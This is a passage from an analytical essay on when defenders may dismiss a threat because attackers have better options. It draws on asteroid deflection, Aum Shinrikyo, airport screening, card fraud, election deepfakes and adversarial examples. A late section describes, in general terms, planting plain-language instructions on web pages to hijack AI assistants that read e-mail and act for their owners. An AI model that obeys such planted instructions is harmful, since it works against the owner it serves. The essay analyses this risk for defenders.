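Ruhl's arguments changed at least one published assessment. Fin Moorhouse had written in a guide for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours that deliberate deflection "could pose the greatest threat to Earth from space this century". Ruhl reports that 80,000 Hours had revised the guide by 4 December 2024. In the current version, *Space governance*, Moorhouse writes that deliberate or accidental deflection "probably won't become a significant threat in the near term". He credits Ruhl with persuading him, noting that aiming is difficult and that there are cheaper, less detectable ways to cause mass destruction. The cheaper alternatives are a reason to expect fewer attacks,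 but they don't affect the risk of accidents.

### Which points depend on a better weapon

Only some of Ruhl's points depend on the attacker having a better option. A slow weapon is unattractive to an attacker who has a fast one, but an attacker with nothing faster might accept the delay. The weapon would be hard to aim, however, even if no other weapon existed.

| Ruhl's point | Dominance claim? | Where it is weakest |
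|---|---|---|
| Asteroids are slow, single-use and hard to procure | Yes | An attacker who is willing to wait |
| They are indiscriminate | Yes | An attacker who wants to kill everyone |
| Anyone able to move one could build simpler weapons | Yes | An attacker who takes over somebody else's mission |
| Advanced civilisations would have better weapons | Yes | A society that already moves asteroids for industry |
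| Aiming is harder than deflecting | No | An attacker who doesn't mind where on Earth it lands |
| Defenders could push the asteroid away again | No | Defenders who notice too late |

Sagan and Ostro had already granted that aiming is harder, but denied that it takes orders of magnitude more effort. Figures from Preston and colleagues suggest that the extra effort depends on what the attacker wants to hit. In their analysis, a 1% error in the push moves the point of impact by about 1,000 kilometres. To be sure of damaging a particular large target, an attacker would have to control the push to one part in 10,000. But the Earth's radius is about 6,400 kilometres, so if the miss grows in proportion to the error, an attacker who aimed at the centre of the planet could get the push wrong by about 6% and still hit it.

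The difficulty of aiming the weapon therefore protects least against people who want to kill everyone, who also wouldn't mind that it kills indiscriminately. To dismiss the threat from them, Ruhl has to rely mainly on the defenders' ability to respond and on the claim that such people would find a simpler method.

Vision of Earth's *Asteroid Manipulation Poster* (2019) disagrees with Ruhl, arguing that a greater ability to move asteroids will increase the advantage of attack over defence. They differ partly because Ruhl considers a contest over one asteroid, in which the defender does have the easier task. But stronger engines also bring more asteroids within an attacker's range, while the number of natural impacts stays the same. Preston and colleagues calculate that asteroids pass within the Moon's distance about 3,600 times as often as they hit the Earth, since the Moon is about 60 Earth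 radii away and 60² is 3,600.

Whether an attacker has a simpler weapon also depends on the size of the asteroid. Preston and colleagues mostly considered asteroids between a few tens and a few hundred metres across, because they thought a threat of mass extinction would not be credible. A nuclear bomb is a good substitute for an asteroid of that size. Sagan and Ostro were worried about asteroids large enough to wreck civilisation, and knew of no other way to do that with only a few nuclear weapons. Ruhl's main substitute for an attacker with that aim is a contagious disease. He says a disease will be simpler "unless humanity gets its act together", so his argument depends on defences against disease staying weak.

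Cost comparisons also depend on what others have already paid for. Preston and colleagues compare the project with proposals to generate solar power in space, which they price at about $254 billion in 1999 dollars. The Manhattan Project cost about $20 billion in 1996 dollars. If a civil space programme had already paid for 95% of the infrastructure, an attacker inside it would need only about $13 billion more. That would be less than the cost of developing nuclear weapons, though biological weapons might still be cheaper.

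### Accidents and hijacked missions

The dominance claims do not apply to accidents, because someone who causes an accident is not choosing between weapons. Sagan and Ostro mention proposals to bring asteroids into orbit around the Earth and mine them for platinum, and a mistake by the miner could cause an impact. Ruhl's point about the size of the target is some reassurance, since most random errors would miss the Earth, but it is less reassuring when the miner is bringing the asteroid close on purpose.

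Ruhl allows for such errors in his list of agreements that donors could support if they took the threat more seriously than he does. The list includes limits on how close to Earth mining companies may bring asteroids and a system for reporting miscalculations. A reader commenting on *Assessing the Risks of Dual-Use SSSB Deflection*, the version of his report on the Effective Altruism Forum, adds that many small changes to orbits might eventually make asteroids across the solar system harder to predict, even if every mission went as planned.

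Ruhl himself raises hijacking in an appendix. His claim that an attacker could build simpler weapons applies to someone who can deflect an asteroid unaided. A group that hijacks a space agency's computers needs hacking skills, but the agency supplies the rockets, engineers and money. Such a group may be unable to make a biological weapon. If so, Reach fails and the group is in the intermediate range.

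He thinks the most likely version would begin with a large asteroid already heading for the Earth. A space agency launches a mission to deflect it, and a terrorist group, perhaps a doomsday cult, disables the mission. The group doesn't have to steer the asteroid itself. Ruhl replies that this could happen only on the very rare occasions when a large asteroid is about to hit, and that donors could pay for better computer security then. This is convincing for the largest asteroids, given the odds that Sagan and Ostro calculated and the long warning they expected.

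Attackers could find a deflection test to hijack more often than a real deflection mission, but they would then have to steer the asteroid towards the Earth. As Ruhl says, a system designed only to nudge an asteroid off one path may not be able to steer it onto another. A mining mission would be a better target than a test or a real deflection mission, because a system that can park an asteroid near the Earth must already be able to steer it accurately.

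### Passing an attack off as natural

An attacker might choose an asteroid because the impact would look like bad luck. Lazarus accepted a harder route into Windows because it was stealthier, and a government might likewise accept a slow, expensive weapon to hide that it had attacked. Ruhl does not consider this motive. He lists the difficulty of concealment among the weapon's problems, because both sides would know about any asteroid large enough to be useful.

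Sagan and Ostro were less sure that the attack would be detected. They asked whether an attacker could hide nuclear explosions behind the asteroid, and whether anyone would pay to watch for them 300 million kilometres away. Preston and colleagues thought a weapons project of this size would be hard to conceal, except perhaps inside a large civil programme that needed the same equipment.

People have already confused natural impacts with attacks. After a meteor exploded over the Russian city of Chelyabinsk, a Russian politician blamed American weapons tests, according to the American Foreign Policy Council's *Defense Technology Briefing Issue 24*. A secret attacker would want the opposite mistake, an attack taken for a natural impact, but the episode suggests that an observer without good tracking data may be unable to tell the two apart.

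Disguising an attack as a natural impact works best with a small asteroid that nobody else has found. If a large one that astronomers had tracked for years changed course without explanation, they would suspect that somebody had moved it. A secret attack cannot serve as a threat, since a government that wants to frighten its neighbours has to tell them what it can do. Deniability is therefore most plausible as a motive for a state that wants to do limited damage without taking the blame, and such a state may have other deniable methods. Considering deniability weakens the case that other weapons are better in every way, but it doesn't make asteroids the best choice.

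### Settlements beyond the Earth

Ruhl draws another exception from Daniel Deudney's book *Dark Skies* (2020). If people settle other parts of the solar system, some of them could bombard the Earth without suffering the effects on its climate. Settlers on Mars would be closer to the main asteroid belt and might know more about moving asteroids because their economy depended on it. The Earth's stronger gravity would also make it easier to hit than their own settlements.

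These changes remove several of the drawbacks on Ruhl's list. He answers that Earth would build defences too, that settlers might be hostile to only some countries on Earth, and that they might prefer to capture Earth's resources. He also repeats that a society with that much energy would use it for faster weapons.

This last reply is strongest for a state planning a war that can choose what to build. It is weaker for a small faction in a mining settlement, which might control an asteroid but have no energy weapon. Ruhl suggests that energy weapons could grow out of civilian power systems, so the faction might have one too. Nobody can check either guess yet. Ruhl accepts that the risk may increase, but thinks so many other weapons are possible that donors would do better to support arms control in general than to prepare for this one. This advice about spending could be right even if some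 future attacker preferred asteroids.

### Aum Shinrikyo

Ruhl names Aum Shinrikyo as a group with an ideology close to wanting everyone dead. It had about 10,000 members in Japan by 1995. On 20 March that year, members released the nerve agent sarin on the Tokyo subway. CTC Sentinel (2026), a terrorism journal from the US military academy at West Point, notes that the attack killed 13 people, although Aum had recruited scientists and had access to hundreds of millions of dollars.

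Richard Danzig, a former US Secretary of the Navy, led a study of the group's weapons programmes, *Aum Shinrikyo* (Yuki, Hough and colleagues, 2011). The researchers interviewed some of the group's former leaders. Philipp Bleek, who worked on the study's early stages, reviews its findings in *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo*.

The cult had simpler ways to kill. Its members had strangled a man who wanted to leave, and had murdered a lawyer, his wife and their baby son. They later bought assault rifles from the former Soviet Union, and equipment to make more. Yet from 1990 they repeatedly attempted biological attacks, which appear to have harmed nobody. They also looked into plasma guns, earthquake machines and mirrors several miles wide to reflect the sun's rays from space, and they bought land in Australia to prospect for uranium.

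Bleek describes several possible motives. The cult's leader, Shoko Asahara, at first taught that his followers could avert a coming apocalypse, then that only they would survive it, and finally that they should hasten it. The last change seems to have followed the 1990 parliamentary election, in which the cult spent millions of dollars and won hardly any votes. The World Religions and Spirituality Project's *Aum Shinrikyō Timeline* adds that Aum came to believe mass destruction would purify the world and punish wrongdoers, and that it intended its first biological attack to punish the voters. Members were also fascinated by futuristic weapons. The cult seems to have revived its biological programme in 1992 because of Asahara's whims.

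If Aum wanted an apocalypse, rifles were not clearly the better option. In an invented example, a group could kill 50 people with rifles or try a weapon that would kill 100,000 if it worked. If the group wanted as many deaths as possible, the second weapon would be the better choice at any chance of success above 1 in 2,000. A group that cared only about ending the world would see no value in rifles, so it would choose the second weapon however small the chance of success. An unusual goal could therefore explain why Aum pursued difficult weapons.

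The cult's members sprayed large quantities of material around Tokyo although their own tests on mice had shown no effect. After failing, they started again without first establishing that they had anything harmful. Bleek describes short attention spans and neglect of technical problems. This looks like poor judgement by the cult's own standards, since a weapon that doesn't work could not help bring about the apocalypse it wanted.

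Asahara eventually decided that Americans had exaggerated the danger of bioterrorism to trick groups like his into wasting their time on it when other weapons might be more effective. Bleek doubts that Washington planned such a deception. But if Asahara meant what he said, he had spent years choosing biological weapons before concluding that he had better options.

In 1988 a follower drowned during a ritual, and Asahara had the body burned in secret to avoid the authorities' attention. The following year the cult strangled the dead follower's best friend. Bleek thinks these early crimes made later ones easier to commit and made it harder for members to leave. The drowning was an accident, so an analyst who had studied only the cult's beliefs and abilities could not have predicted it.

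### What one group can show

Aum had simple ways to kill but still devoted itself to difficult ones, which refutes the claim that nobody would. Aum's example is little evidence of how many other groups would do the same, and Bleek warns against generalising from a single case, particularly such a strange one.

The record of other cases is short and may be incomplete. Bleek knows of only one other attempt by anyone outside a government to make and spread biological weapons of this kind, the anthrax letters mailed in the United States in 2001. But the authorities did not notice Aum's first biological attacks at the time. If another group had failed as completely and never done anything worse, its attempt might still be unknown.

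The *CBRN Annotated Bib*, a survey of writing on unconventional terrorism, notes that both sides of the debate cite Aum. Sceptics point to how little the cult achieved with so much money. On the other side, *A review of the question of WMD terrorism* (2019) notes that several senior public figures in the United States predicted a mass-casualty attack within five or ten years. About 25 years after Aum, terrorists had not carried out one on the scale they feared.

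Aum's case partly supports both sides. The cult's choices are evidence against assuming that attackers take the easy route, but its results suggest that attackers who ignore that route often fail, since an option may be worse partly because it is unlikely to work. A defender who had dismissed Aum's biological programme would have been wrong about what the cult would try but right that the programme would kill nobody.

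Blocking the biological programme early might even have led to more deaths. Aum was also developing chemical weapons, and came to rely on them when the biological ones failed. If the police had closed only the biological laboratories in 1990, the members might have moved sooner to the chemical weapons, which did kill people. Arresting them for the murders they had already committed would have stopped every weapons programme at once. Bleek similarly concludes that a firm response to a group's smaller crimes may prevent larger ones.

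Aum offers mixed support for ignoring asteroid weapons. A group that dreamed of giant mirrors in space would not necessarily have turned down an asteroid because something simpler was available. But Aum never came close to building the mirrors, and it would have had no more success with an asteroid. The cult's inability to build such weapons protected people from them, which is less reassuring if moving asteroids ever becomes an ordinary industry.

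### Telling the explanations apart

One way to tell the explanations apart is to ask what would happen if the agent learned that the better option existed and worked. The burglar who loves locks would still pick the lock, because he has already considered the window and doesn't want it. The burglar who overlooked the window would probably switch to it. The delivery driver's accident would be just as likely as before.

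| Explanation | Is the failure dominated for the agent? | What a defender needs to find out |
|---|---|---|
| Unusual goal | No | What the agent wants |
| Poor judgement | Yes, but the agent chooses it anyway | How often such agents err, and how badly |
| Accident | Nobody compared the options | How often the equipment or its operators fail |

An attacker's goal can limit his options, and he can also judge poorly among those that remain, as Asahara did. His remark suggests that he would have switched weapons earlier if he had known how his programme would turn out, but probably not that he would have settled for rifles.

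Organisations are harder still to classify. Ruhl thinks his weakest objection is probably that militaries choose weapons to suit specific objectives, because large military bureaucracies sometimes pursue weapons of mass destruction of doubtful military use, as the Soviet Union did with biological weapons. This kind of programme might look like poor judgement by the state even if the officials running it were successfully pursuing their own goals, such as a larger budget. Sagan and Ostro similarly wrote that using nuclear weapons against asteroids appealed to parts of the American defence establishment when budgets were falling.

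A defender doesn't always need to know which explanation is right. A rule that keeps mining companies from bringing asteroids close to the Earth would give astronomers more time to respond if one went off course, whether the cause was a fanatic, a badly advised government or a faulty engine. Better intelligence about terrorists' aims would help only with the fanatic.

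## When the better option is closed or the costs change

Attackers can change their methods within a year, even if a defender was right about who they are and what they want. The dominance argument relies on Persistence, the premise that the better option stays open. Defenders who act on the argument tend to undermine that premise by closing the route that attackers prefer. Attackers then turn to the best route left, as Schneier's safe-breaker turned from bribery to threats, and that may be the route the defenders dismissed.

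### Metal detectors at airports

American airports had to start screening passengers by 5 January 1973. According to Landes, in *An Economic Study of US Aircraft Hijacking*, hijackings then fell substantially, and the authorities caught every hijacker from 1973 to 1976. Suppose an analyst in 1972 had dismissed the threat of kidnapping because a terrorist group could get more hostages, and more publicity, by hijacking a plane. That reasoning might have held for only a few more months, until screening made hijacking a worse option.

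*The Effectiveness of Antiterrorism Policies* (Enders and Sandler, 1993) studied what terrorists did instead, using quarterly data on transnational attacks from 1968 to 1988, divided by type. Its main method, vector autoregression, predicts the number of attacks of each type from recent numbers of every type, so it can detect that kidnappings tend to rise after hijackings fall. A separate study of each type would miss this. The paper also used intervention analysis, in combination with vector autoregression, to estimate how much the number of attacks of each type changed once a policy began.

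Metal detectors reduced hijackings, but kidnappings, assassinations and barricade missions (in which attackers seize a building and hold the people inside) increased. Stronger embassies led to fewer barricade missions in the long run, but more assassinations. Enders had expected this. According to the University of Alabama's *Researchers Use Economic Tools in Analyzing Terrorism*, he and Sandler believed that terrorist groups economise on scarce resources much as businesses do, so when one type of attack requires more resources, a group will switch to a similar type. The university reports that groups replaced hijackings one for one with other complex attacks, such as kidnappings.

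After airports installed metal detectors, incidents involving diplomats fell along with hijackings. Enders and Sandler found strong evidence that some types of attack are complements, which rise and fall together, while others are substitutes, where one rises as another falls. A defender who assumes that every blocked attack will return in another form would overlook that blocking one type can also reduce others.

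### How much of the violence moved elsewhere

Few researchers have measured substitution well. Lum, Kennedy and Sherley (2006), in *The Effectiveness of Counter‐Terrorism Strategies*, located more than 20,000 studies of terrorism, but only seven evaluated a counter-terrorism programme with moderate rigour. Five of those covered airport security. CrimeSolutions, a US Justice Department website that rates crime prevention programmes, reports that in the combined results hijackings fell by about 6.25 per period and other attacks rose by about 6.8. Each change was statistically significant, but the effect on all attacks together was not.

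Taken at face value, these averages mean that screening reduced total harm only if the average replacement attack did less than about 92% as much harm as a hijacking (6.25 ÷ 6.8). CrimeSolutions still rates airport screening "promising" because its rating covers only hijackings. That measure may be reasonable for an airline, but a government also has to count the kidnappings.

The averages are less reliable than they look because four of the five studies used data from between 1968 and 1988, so they largely analysed the same events. Their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between studies of five separate periods would be. A combined effect that isn't statistically significant is compatible with complete substitution, but also with a moderate fall or rise in the total. Other things also changed at about the same time as metal detectors were introduced. Landes reports that courts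 in 1972 to 1974 gave convicted hijackers sentences averaging almost 30 years, and that more than a tenth of hijackers after mid-1971 died in the attempt. Some of the fall in hijackings may therefore have had little to do with metal detectors.

Counting attacks also leaves out how bad they are. According to the US National Science Foundation, Sandler concluded that as terrorists moved from attacking facilities to attacking people, there may have been fewer recorded incidents but more harm to people. In the formula for the value of blocking, *h* can rise while the number of attacks falls.

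Whether people switch methods also depends on why they chose the first one. In *Testing a Rational Choice Model of Airline Hijackings*, Dugan, LaFree and Piquero (2005) separated hijackers by motive and found that new attempts became less likely when metal detectors and police at checkpoints made capture more certain. A terrorist group can take hostages somewhere other than on a plane. Someone who hijacks a plane to reach another country gains nothing from a kidnapping, so he may give up. If 6 of every 10 hijackers gave up and the other 4 switched to something equally harmful, screening would prevent 60% of the harm.

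One way to avoid substitution is to make every route less attractive at once, which Bier suggested doing by threatening retaliation. Enders and Sandler's abstract covers one such example, the Reagan administration's "get tough" policy, which produced two laws in 1984 and an air raid on Libya in 1986. The policy had no noticeable long-term effect on attacks against American interests. One policy of one government is weak evidence about deterrence in general, but a defender cannot assume that a threat aimed at every route will work where a barrier on one route did not.

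### The iterated weakest link

Payment cards are a later example, with a different kind of attacker. British banks switched from signatures to PINs for purchases in shops. Böhme and Moore (2010) report that fraud in shops declined, as the banks had expected, but that criminals adapted faster than expected. They went on cloning British cards and withdrew money from foreign cash machines that lacked the new protection. Fraud also rose much higher than forecast in online and other purchases made without the card present. Many banks then began giving customers devices that check PINs for online payments.

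Böhme and Moore call this pattern the iterated weakest link. In their model, a defender protects something valuable against several threats and can block each one by paying for a particular defence. The defender knows what the defences cost but has only estimates of what each attack costs the attacker, who knows the true costs. In each round, the defender chooses which threats to block, and the attacker carries out the cheapest attack left, provided it is profitable. The defender sees which attack was used and can block it in the next round.

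In this example with invented numbers, the attacker gains 20 from a successful attack and the defender loses 20. Each defence takes 3 from the defender every round.

| Route | Attacker's cost, as the defender estimates it | True cost | Profitable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 11 | Yes |
| B | 12 | 24 | No |
| C | 14 | 9 | Yes |
| D | 16 | 22 | No |
| E | 18 | 17 | Yes |

On the defender's estimates, all five routes are profitable and A is the cheapest. A defender who blocks all five pays 15 a round and never suffers an attack. A defender who waits has the following experience:

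| Round | Routes blocked | Route attacked | Defences | Loss | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | C | 0 | 20 | 20 |
| 2 | C | A | 3 | 20 | 23 |
| 3 | C and A | E | 6 | 20 | 26 |
| 4 onwards | C, A and E | None | 9 | 0 | 9 |

Over ten rounds, waiting costs 132 and blocking everything costs 150. The defender who waits suffers three attacks but never pays for defences against B and D, which no attacker would use. The defender does even better by blocking A at the start and then waiting, since A is likely to be profitable even if the estimate is somewhat wrong. This costs 121, because the defender suffers only two attacks.

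In general, suppose that *m* of *N* routes are really profitable, each attack costs the defender *L*, each defence costs *c* a round, and the game lasts *T* rounds, enough for the attacker to reveal every profitable route. Waiting from the start is cheaper than blocking everything when

*m* × *L* < *c* × [(*N* − *m*) × *T* + *m*(*m* + 1)/2]

The left side is the loss from the attacks that reveal the profitable routes. The right side is the money the defender saves by not buying defences that turn out to be unnecessary and by buying others later. In the example, waiting is cheaper from the eighth round onwards. If each attack cost the defender 60 instead of 20, waiting would be cheaper only from the 28th round.

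### When waiting is better

Böhme and Moore calculated results for a defender with an asset worth $1 million, 25 possible threats and a loss of $25,000 from each attack. The cheapest threat is expected to cost the attacker $15,000 and each further one $1,000 more. They compared a defender who has to choose all the defences at the start with one who can add more after each attack. From their figures for the return on security spending, we can work out roughly what each defender pays per round for defences and successful attacks together:

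| Uncertainty about attack costs | Defences, if chosen once | Rounds with an attack | Cost per round | Defences at the start, if more can follow | Rounds with an attack | Cost per round |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 11 | 0% | $16,500 | 11 | 0% | $16,500 |
| 1 | 12 | 2.4% | $19,200 | 9 | 6.1% | $16,900 |
| 4 | 0 | 100% | $25,000 | 7 | 15.7% | $19,500 |
| 8 | 0 | 100% | $25,000 | 3 | 32.7% | $22,300 |

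With no uncertainty, waiting has no advantage, because the defender already knows which 11 threats are worth blocking. At moderate uncertainty, a defender with only one chance to buy defences buys an extra one to be safe. At higher uncertainty, that defender buys none, because it would take too many to be reasonably sure of blocking every profitable attack. A defender who can wait still has a reason to protect something, and does better than the one-chance defender at every level of uncertainty above zero.

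Even this defender starts with several defences. Böhme and Moore's result therefore supports blocking the routes that are almost certainly attractive and leaving the doubtful ones open until an attacker uses them. This is the best case for using the dominance argument as a working rule. The defender ignores a threat for now because attackers seem to have a better option, watches what they do, and changes the decision if their attacks show it was wrong.

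The model can also be used to price better information. Under the second policy, a defender whose uncertainty fell from 4 to 1 would save about $2,600 a round, so an investigation that achieved this would be worth buying if it cost less than that. *The Days Before Zero Day* (2016) extends the model by treating careful engineering before a product's release as an investment that reduces the defender's uncertainty about vulnerabilities and raises the attacker's costs.

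Waiting works only if the defender can survive the attacks that provide the information, a condition many defenders don't meet. In Böhme and Moore's example, an attack costs 2.5% of the asset's value, so the defender can learn from quite a few of them, as a bank can with fraud. If a single attack could destroy the asset, the defender might learn which route was cheapest only when there was nothing left to protect, which is why a government can't take this approach to smallpox.

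The defender also has to notice each attack and work out how it happened. Card fraud usually appears on somebody's statement, but Aum Shinrikyo's first biological attacks went unnoticed, and Lazarus chose its route into Windows because defenders were less likely to see it. In Böhme and Moore's model, the attacker always takes the cheapest route, so the defender can learn from each attack which route that is. An attacker who expects the defender to react may instead keep a good route in reserve and use a worse one in the meantime.

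How quickly each side adapts also matters. A defence that takes five rounds to build lets the attacker repeat the same attack five times. Infostealer developers got around Google's app-bound encryption in about two months, so a browser maker that needed a year to respond would always be behind. Böhme and Moore find that when defences need a large upfront investment, a moderately uncertain defender should buy more of them before any attack.

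Finally, the model includes only the defender's own losses. When a shop waits for fraud to reveal its weakest point, its customers bear some of the losses. Böhme and Moore acknowledge that insecurity also harms the public, and that governments may have to intervene even when waiting is the right choice for the company.

### Election deepfakes in 2024

The ranking can change even if the better option stays open, because the dismissed option can become cheaper, as AI fakery has. In 2024, many people feared that deepfakes (realistic fake recordings or images made with AI) would mislead voters on a large scale. The computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan disagreed in *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They examined every case in *WIRED* magazine's database of AI use in that year's elections worldwide.

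In 39 of the 78 cases, they found no intent to deceive. One candidate with laryngitis openly used a copy of his own voice to speak to voters. For each of the other 39 cases, they estimated what it would have cost to make something similar without AI, for example by hiring an actor or a video editor. It was never more than a few hundred dollars.

Ordinary fakes were also more common. Kapoor and Narayanan cite a News Literacy Project count of misinformation about the American election, in which "cheap fakes", made without AI, appeared seven times as often as AI-generated content. In one video, stage actors falsely accused Kamala Harris of involvement in a hit-and-run accident. In India, someone cut the word "not" from a video of the opposition politician Rahul Gandhi so that he appeared to predict his opponent's victory.

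This resembles the dominance argument, but the evidence does not show that ordinary fakery was always the better option. In January 2024, voters in New Hampshire received calls in which an AI copy of President Biden's voice asked them not to vote in the primary. The man who made the recording said it took him 20 minutes and cost $1, according to the fact-checking organisation PolitiFact. As Kapoor and Narayanan point out, a human impersonator could have done the job, so AI was replaceable. But it was not dominated, because an impersonator would almost certainly have cost more.

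Kapoor and Narayanan's evidence better supports a claim about the value of blocking a tool. Without AI, the caller could have hired somebody for a few hundred dollars and reached the same voters. Blocking a tool does little good when a substitute is nearly as cheap, even if the user prefers the tool. Using AI also hardly changed the legal risk. The consultant behind the calls faced a $6 million fine and 13 felony charges, but they note that the authorities enforce the rules on such calls whether or not the caller uses AI.

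Kapoor and Narayanan had a second argument, which doesn't depend on the price of fakes. People mostly accept false stories that fit what they already believe, so a crude fake is enough for those who agree with it, and even a polished one rarely persuades anyone else. More fakes would compete for the attention of the same partisans. The two therefore did not expect better and cheaper AI to make much difference.

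### The 2026 midterms

Two years later, American campaigns spent more than 3,000 times as much promoting AI-generated ads as they had in the 2024 cycle, according to Deck (2026), *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms*. Republican-affiliated groups accounted for 90% of the ads.

The totals had grown quickly during the year. *Majority of Ads and Spending Are Pro-Republican* (2026), by the Wesleyan Media Project, a university group that tracks political advertising, counted at least 164 ads by early September, up from 33 in the group's first report in May. Advertisers had spent just under $80 million on them. By mid-October the group's count had reached 220, according to Greenwood (2026), in *Political Advertisers Have Spent At Least $137 Million on AI-Generated Ads*.

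Anyone who used the 2024 argument to predict that campaigns wouldn't use AI was wrong. But the spending figures don't show that AI had overtaken ordinary methods of deceiving people.

The $137 million was spent on showing the 220 ads, not making them, and averages about $620,000 an ad. Saving $300 on an actor or an editor would equal about 0.05% of that. Such a small saving can hardly explain why campaigns turned to AI, although AI may save them much more when it replaces a film crew. The figures fit Kapoor and Narayanan's earlier point that AI makes misinformation cheaper to create but not to distribute.

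The count also covers much more than deception. The Wesleyan group looked for visuals made with AI as well as deepfakes that show people doing or saying things they never did. The Texas Tribune (2026) describes uses that range from animated satire to sophisticated deepfakes. An ad with an AI-generated picture of a factory in the background would add its whole budget to the total. If $187 million is more than 3,000 times the 2024 figure, that figure was at most about $62,000, which is less than the cost of a typical ad in 2026 and so small that almost any regular use of AI would look like a huge increase.

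Some of the ads come close to the fakery people feared. Republican groups used AI to make opponents appear beside polarising Democrats such as Hillary Clinton, according to a *New York Times* report quoted in Political Wire's *$137 Million in AI-Generated Ads Flood the Midterms* (2026). *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports that more than 70% of the AI campaign videos in one study carried no disclosure. *We’ve tracked $80M of spending on almost 170 AI‑generated political ads* (Ridout and Franz, 2026) attributes missing disclosures to a patchwork of state laws.

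Photo editors could put two politicians in the same picture long before 2026, so campaigns that used AI for this chose it over an ordinary alternative. AI was probably faster and more convenient for them. *AI Is Reshaping Political Ads* (Bonn, 2026) also describes the ads as cheaper and harder for voters to spot. The ranking has therefore probably reversed for some tasks within paid advertising. To find out whether it has reversed for deception in general, researchers would need to count AI fakes and ordinary fakes on the same basis, as the News Literacy Project did in 2024, when it found seven ordinary fakes for every AI fake. A ratio below one to one would be good evidence of a reversal.

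The people who make such content may care more about legal and reputational risk than about price or quality. *Generative Propaganda* (2025) reports that influencers, political consultants and other creators often make their use of AI obvious, or use it to promote someone, to limit both risks. It contrasts this with explanations based on quality, cost and distribution, including Kapoor and Narayanan's. If legal risk holds creators back, a change in disclosure law could alter their behaviour more than a better video generator would. Reputational risk could still discourage use. FiftyPlusOne's *AI campaign ads are becoming more common* reports that more than half of campaign consultants use AI regularly, but also that growing evidence suggests such ads may backfire.

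None of this refutes Kapoor and Narayanan's argument about demand. Campaign spending reflects what campaigns think is worth showing to voters, but it is weak evidence of how many voters believed something false as a result. The 2026 figures refute the conclusion that AI fakery won't happen, but the fakery may still add little to the harm.

### Adversarial examples

Adversarial examples, inputs designed to make an AI model err, have been dismissed for longer. Gilmer and colleagues objected in 2018 that attackers usually had simpler means, such as knocking over a stop sign. In *"Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients"* (2022), Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues compared research with practice. Much of the research assumed that attackers compute gradients, which show how each small change to an input would alter the model's output, and use them to find the smallest change that fools the model.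 Apruzzese and colleagues found that real attackers mostly used simple tactics, and that the people who defend working systems had therefore given adversarial examples little priority.

The simple tactics have since become much more powerful, because the models have changed. Fooling a model that recognises road signs with an invisible alteration to an image requires mathematics. A language model takes in ordinary text, so somebody who wants an AI assistant to misbehave can write instructions on a web page and wait for the assistant to read them. Chrome's developers accept reports of such pages for this reason. Most participants in the on-screen biology trial also reported little difficulty with the models' safeguards.

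What an attacker can gain has changed along with the method. Causing a stop sign to be misread gives an attacker nothing that removing the sign would not. Attacking an assistant that can read its owner's e-mail and act on the owner's behalf may give an attacker something new. Unlike the usual, simpler method of tricking the owner with a false message, this attack can work without the owner making a mistake.

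So the 2022 title may still be true of most attackers, but the reassurance people drew from it is out of date. They reasoned that because attackers would not calculate their inputs, fooling the model was a minor threat. That doesn't follow when anyone can mislead the model in plain English.

Calculated attacks could also return as plain-language ones stop working. Suppose, with invented numbers, that fooling an assistant is worth $50 to an attacker. A plain-language attack costs $1 and works 90% of the time, and a calculated attack costs $20 and works 95% of the time. After costs, the attacker gains an average of $44 from the plain-language attack and $27.50 from the calculated one. If developers then train the assistant until the plain-language attack works only 10% of the time, its average gain falls to $4, and the calculated attack becomes the better choice unless the training stops it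 too.

The calculated attack is probably getting easier too. An attacker needs a model's weights to compute its gradients exactly, and anyone can now download the weights of some capable models. AI can also supply some of the skill, since writing code to attack another model is the same general kind of work that GLM-5.3 did when it built attacks on Firefox. These changes don't affect the stop sign example, because knocking a sign over is still easier than repainting it.

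### What to write down

These dismissals went out of date for different reasons, but a short record could have helped in each case. It should name the better option that the defender is relying on and the event that would reopen the question. "Attackers have easier methods" is too vague, because nobody can check whether an unnamed method is still available. The table shows what some records might have contained:

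| Threat set aside | Better option relied on | Event that reopens the question |
|---|---|---|
| Kidnapping, in 1972 | Hijacking a plane | Airports begin to screen passengers |
| Withdrawals abroad with cloned cards | Fraud in British shops | Shops start to require a PIN |
| AI fakes in elections | Actors and ordinary editing | AI fakes outnumber ordinary ones in a count that covers both |
| A subtly altered stop sign | Knocking the sign over | Cars begin to use maps that show where signs should be |
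| Calculated attacks on an AI assistant | Plain-language instructions | Assistants reliably resist those instructions |

Most of these events are improvements in somebody's defences, and the defender who makes the improvement may not be the one who relied on the weakness. Airports installed the metal detectors, but diplomats and other possible kidnap victims needed to know about the consequences. A note should therefore be attached to the better option as well as to the dismissed threat, so that whoever plans to close that option learns which other decisions assumed it would stay open. In the factory example, the team that protects the computers would find a note to talk to whoever is responsible for the door.

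The event also has to come early enough to leave time to prepare. Wesleyan's count of AI ads rose fivefold between May and early September 2026, so a legislature that waited in May for a clear trend and then needed a year to pass a disclosure law would have missed the election. A defence that takes a year to prepare needs a trigger at least a year before the expected harm, such as a fall in the price of the tool or a successful demonstration by researchers. The first attack can serve as the trigger if it is a fraud that costs $25,000, but not if it is a catastrophe.

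A criminal group may find a cheaper method, or an attacker's aims may change, without any visible sign. The record therefore needs to name someone who will check the ranking again on a set date, even if nothing seems to have happened.
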